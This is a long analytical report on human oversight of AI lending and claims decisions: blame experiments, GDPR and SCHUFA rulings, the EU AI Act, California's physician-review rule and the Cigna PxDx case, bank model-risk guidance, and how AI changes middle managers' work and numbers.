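The experiments closest to the bakery loan give less support to the idea of cover. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 online participants about a two-member bank loan team. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and the scenario didn't say which member had caused it. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between an employee and a teammate, either a colleague or an AI system.

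The employee received 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI system. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In one scenario about discrimination, they gave themselves 56 points when working with AI and 45 when working with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people's belief that an AI system has less freedom to choose what it does. In the experiment that measured this perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the difference.

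So a branch manager may be more exposed if her recommendations come from software instead of a loan officer. But participants still assigned the AI system between a third and a half of the responsibility, so she may be better off than if she had decided alone. The experiments can't give a value for *k*, because they didn't vary whether the employee had followed or overridden the system. Participants also couldn't blame anyone else, such as the bank or the company that made the software.

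Workplace reports suggest that managers try to shift blame to AI. Some companies now give AI agents formal roles and a place on the organisation chart. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* describes research in which managers blamed these agents when things went wrong, although they readily took responsibility for human staff's mistakes. They were also 16% worse at spotting the agents' mistakes. Rogelberg's (2026) *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* likewise reports that staff are more likely to blame AI "employees" for errors at work.

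Giving an AI system a job title may make it seem more autonomous, and if Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is right, the system would then attract more blame. People also find it easier to accept responsibility in an online scenario than in front of their own boss. Managers could also be wrong about how much protection they have. An approver's decisions depend on the blame she expects, so she might follow a system to protect herself, only for her superiors to blame her anyway.

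### Who takes the AI system's share?

If people blame the AI system, someone else may still have to bear its share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in scenarios such as one where an AI agent deletes a business's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system in at least one scenario. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

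In one scenario, three of the jurors started by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One of them then moved the system's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the victim, the company and the user in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the user's share to 41%. The third raised the user's share to 45% and the victim's to 25%, and cut the company's to 30%.

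Of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI system, 73% moved at least some of that blame to the user or the victim. This overstates the problem because it includes people who redistributed the blame proportionally. Only 27% gave the user or the victim more than a proportional amount, and the user was among those given more in 16 of 95 responses. Most of these jurors therefore didn't treat the user as a crumple zone for the system, though some did.

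A manager who approves an AI system's proposals because her employer requires it is in a different position from a user who gives the system instructions. If a loan goes bad, the bank will probably investigate by reading the file, which lists the officer, the branch manager and the committee members. Unless the bank also records who chose the system and who set the accepted level of risk, those people may never have to explain their decisions.

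## Whom does the law hold answerable?

Some laws apply to people whom the bakery's loan file leaves out. European judges have examined what actually decided a case, even when a person had signed the decision. A newer EU law requires a capable overseer, California allows only a qualified professional to make certain refusals, and bank supervisors in Britain and the United States want particular people to take responsibility for lending or for testing the models behind it. No single bank would face all these rules, but applying each to the same loan makes them easier to compare. Under most of them, if the approver's check was only a formality, the organisation is answerable rather than the approver.

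### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. TLT's *SCHUFA case* describes the article as a prohibition. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* lists the safeguards, which allow the person to ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the result.

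In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a bank to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign every recommendation. A German bank had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, who had a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Noguera explains in a short commentary on the judgment that this applied even though a bank employee took the final decision.

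The court relied partly on the German court's description of the bank's practice, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

If an outside company supplied the bakery's recommendation, the same reasoning could make that company answerable for it. If the bank runs the system itself, having the branch manager sign won't take the loan outside Article 22 unless she really considers it. A legal commentary on Mondaq draws the line there: the rule doesn't apply when a person at the bank decides after real reflection, but it does when her involvement is only apparent. (The GDPR protects people and not companies, so the bakery's owner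 would have to be trading in her own name, or the system would have to be assessing her as a guarantor.)

A bank might use its override rate to judge whether the law would treat its system as making the lending decisions, but the overall rate can mislead. Suppose the system recommends lending in 80 cases and refusing in 20. The approvers change the amount in 20 of the 80 and lend to only one of the 20 applicants the system would refuse. Their 21% override rate looks like active oversight, but 95% of the recommended refusals stand. Refusals were what mattered in the SCHUFA case, although the court set no percentage threshold.

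Counting how often approvers overrule the system can also be unfair to careful ones. If the system is right about 95% of the people it would refuse, an approver who studies every file and corrects only the mistakes will follow it 95% of the time, almost as often as a colleague who approves everything unread. As the system becomes more accurate, her work will look more automated to anyone who judges only by outcomes.

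Later rulings have mostly concerned what applicants can find out. In a February 2025 ruling on the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedures and principles that produced their result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* reports that the explanation must be clear and easy to understand, because people need it to contest a decision or ask for human intervention.

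German courts then disagreed about how much SCHUFA had to disclose. Janal (2026) described the question in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, a month before Germany's top civil court ruled on it in four cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the court ruled against SCHUFA. The company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret, and must explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They sent the four cases back to Dresden for rehearing, so exactly how much SCHUFA must explain remains open.

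The penalties can be large. Duman (2026), in *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine*, says that Uber was fined for deactivating drivers automatically without human review. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, also links the fine to Article 22. But because the case involved no human review, it gives little guidance on how much review is enough.

These cases also don't show whether bank staff now read files more carefully. PwC Legal advises firms that rely on credit scores to adopt safeguards such as genuine human intervention. A bank worried about the "almost all cases" test could more easily encourage its managers to override a few more refusals, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those extra overrides could make results worse, as overrides by most of the bail judges did.

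### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it applies to them whether or not a person approves the result. If a person at a bank made the real decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would therefore not apply, but the Act still would.

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. They should be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system, particularly when the system makes recommendations.

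Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. An organisation that fails to do so can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not create a fine for the overseer.

For the bakery's loan, the bank would have to choose an overseer, teach her where the system tends to fail, and let her depart from its recommendation. A branch manager who needed head office's permission to refuse a recommended loan would probably lack the required authority. It is less clear whether six minutes per file counts as enough support, because Article 26 sets no minimum checking time. The Act also doesn't require someone to review every loan, so the bank might comply by giving a small expert team the power to monitor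 the system's results and intervene.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's two independent approvers and would rule out a chain in which the second person sees only that the first has agreed. The Act does not require this for credit.

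These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses with the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank that installs its system in 2027 might have longer to comply.

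Nobody can yet measure how the duties affect approvers. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had legal training and were free to override it, so competence and authority may not be enough by themselves. Teaching approvers where a particular system fails might help more.

### Refusals that only a doctor may make

Under section 1367.01 of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) kept this rule and added that an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds.

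The bill also requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances before deciding. The AI Act, by contrast, describes the overseer but not what she should read. A parallel section of the state's Insurance Code covers other health insurers, and the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) gives guidance on it.

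The insurer bears the legal penalties. The regulator can fine it for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. But the doctor responsible for a denial is easy to identify, because a written denial to the treating physician must include that doctor's name and direct telephone number.

The rule is one-sided because other staff may approve a request, and the bill's ban on decisions by software doesn't mention approvals. A similar rule for banks would let the AI system grant the bakery's loan in full by itself, but a qualified lender would have to read the officer's file before refusing the loan or cutting it from $70,000 to $60,000. That would protect the applicant but do nothing to stop bad loans, which are the mistakes that cost the bank most.

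### Approval in 1.2 seconds

The older California rule was already in force in 2023, when ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna had its doctors deny claims. A system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the codes didn't match, the claim went to one of the company's medical directors for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files.

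According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That makes 100 hours of work. At six minutes each, the same claims would have taken 30,000 hours, or nearly 90 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period.

Cigna wanted quick denials because ordinary ones were expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial reviewed by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay claims for inexpensive tests than to deny them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. A proper review would have used up that saving of about $135 a claim. A rule that requires real checking therefore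 makes small denials expensive, and an insurer can avoid the expense by having a doctor sign denials without reviewing the claims.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so few patients were likely to expose a mistake. One patient who appealed was a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna had refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, which had found a deficiency.

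Cigna replied that the report misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, reviews claims only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of them. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different code or appeal. Cigna added that the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.

Both sets of figures could be right. If the 94% payment rate also held for those two months, 300,000 denials would mean that the system had reviewed about five million claims. But a high payment rate does not show that anyone considered the other 6%. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an algorithm, but that dispute would matter little under the 2024 law, since "other software tool" presumably includes a program that matches codes.

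Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, because they used PxDx to approve or deny claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity, and the judge found that this could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted that the patients had described a violation of the older California rule, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can hardly oversee the software.

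At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six also lost their claims about PxDx itself, because Cigna submitted a sworn statement that the system had not reviewed their cases and they had no evidence to the contrary. A patient cannot easily show that nobody read her file when only the insurer has the records.

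The case is still some way from a verdict. Two named plaintiffs remain after the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. By then Cigna had handed over most of its documents, and the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) puts the total at nearly 2.1 million pages. It proposes a March 2027 deadline for the two sides to finish arguing over whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger group of patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

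The California judge looked at what the doctors allegedly did, while the CJEU looked at how often a poor score led to refusal. The judge's approach is fairer to an approver who reads the file carefully and agrees with the recommendation. For the bakery's loan, it would mean asking whether the branch manager opened the officer's file, how long she spent on it and whether she considered anything besides the recommendation. The bank's software could record much of this, but a manager who knows the bank is timing her can leave the file open while she does something else.

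If ProPublica's figures are right, the Cigna case is good evidence that a law requiring a professional's decision doesn't ensure that the professional thinks about it. Whether the 2024 law has done better is unknown. Finding out would require figures on review times, denial rates and successful appeals from before and after it took effect.

### A named senior manager

Britain makes individual executives answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, a bank must give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager in charge, but they must show that she did not take the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in her position. The government consulted in 2025 on reducing the regime's administrative burden.

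Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has also expected banks to make a senior manager responsible for managing the risks of their models if they use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

The bakery's file would still list only the officer, the branch manager and the committee, but the regulator would know whom to ask about the system. This would reduce the risk that the branch manager becomes a moral crumple zone for choices made at head office. It would not make an executive answerable for the bakery's missed payments, because a bad loan does not by itself break any rule. She would be at greater risk if approvers across the bank had been signing recommendations without reading them, if that had led to a breach, and if she had never checked.

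Buying the system from a supplier would not necessarily protect her. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly and got enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

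In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, more than nine in ten surveyed firms said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the answer concerns conduct in general, so it does not show that a branch manager three levels below the responsible executive reads her files more closely. An executive who must prove she took reasonable steps may find it easier to collect signatures than to find out what people did before signing.

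### Testing the model instead of the file

American bank supervisors have concentrated on the model behind a recommendation. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their best-known guidance, from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that they also withdrew, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

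The new guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning that experts should examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. A branch manager who approves loans lacks the modelling expertise and has little of the standing, so her approval could not count as effective challenge.

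Validation in this sense means testing whether a model works as expected, normally before the bank first uses it. It differs from the manager's validation role, which is to check proposals one at a time. The guidance warns about conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. It does not require separate departments, because it treats the rigour of the review as more important than how the bank arranges its staff. If a supplier keeps its code secret, the bank should still try to understand the model and compare its results with what actually happens.

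Testing the model can reveal errors that no approver could see. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have an estimated 6% chance of default, but the true figure is 9%. The bank would expect 60 defaults and see about 90, a difference too large to be luck. A branch manager with 20 of those borrowers would expect one or two defaults under either figure, so she could approve loans for years without learning that the estimate was wrong. But the bank could not have learned about the supermarket opening in the bakery's street by testing the model.

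The guidance places little legal pressure on anyone. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also barely covers how approvers should read individual files. Approvers might even check files less carefully once they know that experts have validated the model, just as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have become less careful when given better recommendations.

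The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Under the guidance, banks should decide how to control these systems. The 6% estimate in the bakery's file could come from a conventional statistical model, which the guidance covers. If a language model turned that estimate into "Lend $60,000 over five years" and wrote the paragraph of reasons, the guidance would not cover the language model, even though its output is what the approvers are most likely to read.

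## How has the middle manager's job changed, and are there fewer of them?

AI can change much of a branch manager's daily work without changing her title or signing limit. In the workplaces that researchers have studied most closely, AI has taken over judgements that staff used to make, created new work in interpreting its output, or given staff instructions that used to come from a manager. There is much less evidence on whether companies employ fewer middle managers as a result.

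### When the system makes the judgement

At one large banking group in Germany, loan consultants went from deciding on loans to typing in customers' details. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 39 consultants and 14 managers there in 2019, along with 11 people at the bank's software supplier. The supplier had first provided a tool whose recommendations consultants could change or ignore. In 2017 it launched a version, called CleverLoan in the study, that decided on private loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. Consultants could not override it, but they still had to tell customers the result. CleverLoan did not cover commercial loans like the bakery's, though the bank planned to extend such systems to commercial lending.

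Experienced consultants felt demoted, and one described the job as data entry that anyone could do. Some put more effort into selling other products, where the system left them more freedom. Staff who had come from the front desk felt promoted, because they could now work as consultants after a short training course. One of them liked that refusals were final, because this ended arguments with customers. The bank had too many service staff and too few qualified consultants, so the system helped it fill consultant roles without dismissing people.

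Some of the judgement moved to the supplier. CleverLoan learned, for example, that people who had recently arrived in Germany defaulted more often, and it began refusing anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve the new rule, which then applied to every branch. Consultants would once have weighed a short stay customer by customer. The supplier didn't share the lending criteria with the bank's own managers, so they couldn't check the system's decisions.

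Some consultants got round the ban on overrides by changing the data they entered, which made these overrides harder to see. One said that entering a stay of two years instead of one could turn a refusal into an approval. The supplier monitored such changes. Its former chief executive said it usually let a single consultant's changes pass but responded when it found a cluster in one branch, and in severe cases could contact the branch's management. A branch manager might therefore hear from the supplier about her staff's data entry even though she had no say in the loans themselves.

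Newcomers could ask the supplier questions by live chat, and one valued not having to admit ignorance to colleagues. So some of the coaching that senior staff might have done also moved out of the branch. Strich and colleagues say defaults fell and profits rose, but they give no figures. They focused on how consultants saw themselves, so they report less about the branch managers' work.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people working with AI in health care, finance and management. Two of them, both American bank branch managers, described a similar loss of discretion. At their banks, an automated system approved or refused loans and staff told the customer. The managers recalled applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. In the bakery's bank, a case like that would go to someone senior who could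 make an exception. The software at the managers' banks gave staff few ways to add the missing circumstances or change the result.

A loan officer in the same study remembered two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he couldn't explain why. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker still has to answer for an outcome after the authority over it has moved to an AI system. Unlike people in a moral crumple zone, these workers had to account for the system's decisions every day, including the correct ones.

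### When someone has to interpret the predictions

A crime prediction system made a group of back-office staff in the Dutch police more influential. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on 31 months of observation that began in 2016. The system divided the country into small squares and coloured those where it expected a burglary, car theft or similar crime. Local police managers were supposed to use the map when deciding where to send officers, but they hardly looked at it. "You lost me at http," one told a colleague. The police therefore asked intelligence officers, whose low-status job had been to look things up in databases, to turn the predictions into something managers could use.

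At first the intelligence officers passed the predictions on. To compile the list, they made 168 menu selections every week, one for each of four types of crime in each four-hour period. Managers found the lists too long and ignored them. The officers then tried to explain the predictions by searching police records for active suspects and asking local colleagues what kinds of locks and street lighting an area had. But they could not find out why the system had coloured a given square. Eventually they began replacing its predictions with recommendations based on their own crime figures, and one officer said that managers always followed these recommendations.

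The managers kept their formal authority, but much of the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, moved to the intelligence officers, although the police had introduced the system so that its predictions would guide these decisions. Managers usually followed the weekly advice, so anyone who measured how often they did might have credited the algorithm.

The study did not test whether the officers' recommendations prevented more crime than the system's would have. The officers knew more about local conditions than the system did, but extra information did not help most of the bail judges. To find out, the police could have recorded both sets of recommendations and compared them with the crimes that followed, although patrols sent to an area may prevent the crime predicted there.

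Some of the obscurity was avoidable. The system used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with 47 predictors, and the factors that contribute most to such a model's predictions are fairly easy to list. One officer said that even the top three would help. The data scientists had assumed that the officers needed only the maps. A current AI system could add a paragraph of reasons, like the one in the bakery's file, but the officers would still need a way to check it.

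The doctors in Lee and colleagues' study used AI for advice, checked its findings against their own clinical judgement, and made the final decision themselves. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when the quality of a scan was likely to limit its performance. He also thought experts and trainees needed different explanations, but the system gave everyone the same one. A manager who supervises both experienced and new loan officers faces a similar difficulty, because a short warning that helps the experienced ones may teach the new ones very little.

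### When the system gives the instructions

A third arrangement in Lee and colleagues' study affects managers more directly, because the AI system does some of their traditional work. At a multinational chain, scheduling software assigned staff to shifts and stations. "It's like a new manager," one crew member said. Someone now came in once a week to check whether staff were following the system. Another crew member admitted following it for a while after each visit, then going back to what they preferred.

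Staff also lost someone to ask about their assignments. One worker noticed that the same colleague was always at the bar and suspected that the software favoured fast workers, but he had no way to find out. He missed the contact he used to have with managers and other staff. A manager who hands out shifts can explain an unpopular choice, hear about a problem at home or let two people swap. If the software takes over the schedule and the manager only checks compliance, the company may lose these conversations without having decided to.

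Managers can also face pressure to follow a system's recommendations. A human resources director said that his team usually followed the system's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Following the recommendation was the default, as in Allegheny County, but it depended on colleagues' expectations instead of a rule in the software. A supply-chain analyst took the opposite view from the crew members, complaining that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

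These accounts from 16 people show what can happen, but not how common it is. Each arrangement also came mainly from one sector, so the differences may reflect hospitals, banks and shift work more than the role of the AI. The interviews were the first half of each session, and the researchers had already reported the second half in 2024, so the interviews also predate the most capable AI agents.

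The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports the largest survey of managers, which asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. The gap between countries was widest for software that evaluates workers, which 90% of managers reported in the United States, 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

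The OECD's definition includes ordinary software, so these figures are not adoption rates for AI. Even a program that only records working hours counts as a monitoring tool. The survey is better evidence that software has become a normal part of managing than that AI has recently transformed it.

Among managers who use these tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, which they attributed to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. The working paper behind the summary, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), adds that managers often felt more satisfied with their jobs. The same schedule can give more control to the person who supervises it and less to the people who have to follow it, which may explain why the crew members' experience seems so different.

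Managers are also poor judges of whether their decisions have improved. The recruiting managers who overrode the hiring test presumably thought they were choosing better people, but the people they chose left sooner. American managers commonly believed that the software reduced bias in decisions, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to believe it had no effect or increased bias.

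Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Two other concerns, at 27% each, were that the software's logic was hard to follow and that it did not adequately protect workers' health. Almost 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, most often guidelines. Many firms must therefore have guidelines for the software without making clear to their managers who is accountable for its mistakes.

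In the same survey, 60% of respondents said managers now need more analytical skills and 3% said they need fewer, while 32% said managers need more social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts. A manager who has to interpret a system's output and then persuade a reluctant team to act on it would need both.

### More to check, less to coordinate

When staff use AI to produce work faster, their managers have more to check. *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports on 18 interviews with partners, managers and junior consultants at two large consulting firms. Junior consultants said that desk research that once took days now took half an hour. Their managers had to find the errors in this work, teach the juniors to use AI, and explain it to clients, all while keeping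 their other duties. They also had to decide for themselves when AI output was good enough, because the firms had set few common standards.

Suppose a manager has five junior consultants who each finish a piece of work every two days, and she needs half an hour to check each piece. Checking takes her just over 6 hours a week. If AI doubles the juniors' speed, it takes 12.5 hours, and if they become four times as fast, it takes 25. She would have much more to do even if the work were no worse than before. This effect did not arise in the earlier model of workers and experts because the number of cases was fixed.

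The interviews can't show how large the increase was. Eighteen people spread over three levels can include only a few managers, and the article combines several people's accounts to describe a typical manager's day. It doesn't record how managers spent their time before AI. Still, its description fits the early stage of Xu and colleagues' model, in which spans of control narrow before they widen.

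The article also suggests that if managers are too busy checking work to teach junior consultants, the firm may later have fewer people who can check it. Junior consultants used to learn by building an analysis from scratch and having a manager critique it. They can now produce a polished document before they can tell whether its argument is weak. According to the interviews, teams coped better when the firm temporarily lowered its billable-work targets and set aside time for sharing what people had learned.

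Software development offers evidence that AI can reduce other parts of a manager's job. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025) describes a study by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues of 50,032 developers between 2022 and 2024. Half of them used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The researchers classified more than 2.4 million actions on GitHub as coding or project management. Access to Copilot raised coding as a share of all activity by 5% and lowered project management by 10%.

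Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the change to developers working more independently. Developers with Copilot worked in smaller groups and were less likely to ask a manager or colleague for help, so there was less to coordinate. Less skilled developers benefited most. These findings are close to what Garicano's theory predicts when knowledge becomes easier to obtain.

The study measured what developers did and did not count managers or track their hours. Project management could also take up a smaller share of activity without decreasing in amount. If it fell from 40% to 36% of a team's activity while total activity rose 11%, the team would have about as much project management to do as before. The researchers expect companies to need fewer middle managers, which is a reasonable forecast from these results, but they did not observe it.

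The tool in the study mainly suggested short pieces of code, whereas companies now use AI agents that carry out whole tasks. In *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, Goldman (2026) quotes Andy Williamson, the head of a training company, who thinks a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people. He says software can now handle that work, and that the skill managers need is giving agents the right tasks and checking their work.

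Such a manager gains time only if AI saves more hours of meetings than it adds in checking. Meetings that fill a third of a 40-hour week take about 13 hours. If AI made them all unnecessary and her juniors became twice as fast, the consulting manager in the example would gain about 7 hours a week. If her juniors became four times as fast, the extra checking would take almost 19 hours, and she would lose more than 5 hours a week.

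### Are there fewer middle managers?

A manager's job can change a great deal without disappearing. Mayer, who worked on the German bank study, has seen the same in radiology and recruiting. In LMU's *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths*, she says that in most cases AI changes professionals' roles instead of replacing them. Finding out whether companies have fewer middle managers requires headcount data.

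Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, studied American public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. They worked out each person's level from the job titles and descriptions in a large collection of CVs, and measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills. When that share grew by one standard deviation more, the share of junior staff grew by 1.6 percentage points more. The share of team leaders and middle managers fell by 0.8 points, and that of senior managers by about the same.

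Firms that invested in AI became slightly flatter, but a fall in middle managers' share of staff does not have to mean fewer of them. If a firm has 1,000 staff, including 250 middle managers, and their share drops from 25% to 24.2%, the firm needs to grow by only a little over 3% to keep all 250. Babina and colleagues had found earlier that firms investing in AI tended to grow, so many of these firms may have ended the period with more middle managers than they started with, and with many more juniors.

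The study ends before generative AI, but more recent figures also link AI with employment growth. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched AI spending at 21,559 American firms with staff records. After adopting AI, the firms that spent most on it increased employment by about 10% and entry-level employment by 12%, while firms that spent little saw no clear change. If entry-level jobs made up 40% of the total before adoption, all other jobs grew by about 9%.

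Those other jobs include specialists as well as managers, so the number of managers could still have fallen. Firms that were about to expand may also have been more willing to spend on AI. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, the payments company whose records they used. Even so, the results don't suggest that firms that use AI heavily are generally shrinking.

Surveys give a more dramatic impression. Goldman reports that 41% of 15,000 professionals surveyed by the consulting firm Korn Ferry said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. That is a share of employees, not companies, so a few very large employers could account for much of it. It also doesn't measure how many managers lost their jobs.

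The number of managers a firm loses can vary widely even when it removes just one level. The firm with 64 workers, three levels above them and four subordinates for each manager has 16 front-line managers, four middle managers and one person at the top, or 21 in all. If it removes the four middle managers and the other 16 report straight to the top, it loses 19% of its managers. If it instead gives each manager eight subordinates, it needs only nine managers and loses 57%. In either case, people at the firm could truthfully tell Korn Ferry that it had cut a layer of management.

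According to AAPL's reprint, the research firm Gartner made the much bolder forecast that 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure in 2026, eliminating more than half of their middle-management positions. If these organisations were of average size and the others kept all their managers, more than a tenth of middle-management jobs would disappear. Cutting more than half of an organisation's middle managers also means roughly doubling the span of control, as the example with 64 workers shows. That would be difficult if managers still had to sign off on every case.

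The year is almost over, and these figures don't suggest that the forecast has come true, although none of them tests it directly. Korn Ferry's 41% does not confirm Gartner's 20%, because trimming a layer is a much smaller change than removing half the middle managers and need not have involved AI. In June 2026, Goldman described the flattening of companies as still "far from mainstream", with the largest changes in firms that already had sophisticated technology.

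Many business leaders think most of the cuts are still to come. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research organisation. In the results, published in October, 38% expected fewer middle managers as companies adopt AI, and 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders. Only 4% expected cuts at the very top. Leaders may be right that their own jobs are harder to automate, but they also have more say over which jobs are cut.

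### Is AI the cause or the explanation?

A company can remove managers while adopting AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. Firms were becoming flatter long before they used AI for this kind of work. Babina and colleagues cite studies of flattening firms from 2006 and 2010, the second of which examined the effect of freer trade. Edwige Sacco, who leads workforce innovation at the accounting firm KPMG, told Harvard Business Review that the firm was already moving towards a flatter structure when it adopted generative AI. According to the article on overloaded consultants, layoffs and reorganisations had left fewer people supervising more employees before AI added to their work.

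Korn Ferry's 41% therefore can't show how much AI contributed to the loss of layers without a comparison to similar companies that don't use AI. Suppose 41% of employees at companies that use AI reported fewer layers, and 35% of employees at similar companies without it reported the same. AI could then account for about one in seven of the reports at companies that use it. If the second figure were 10%, AI could account for about three-quarters.

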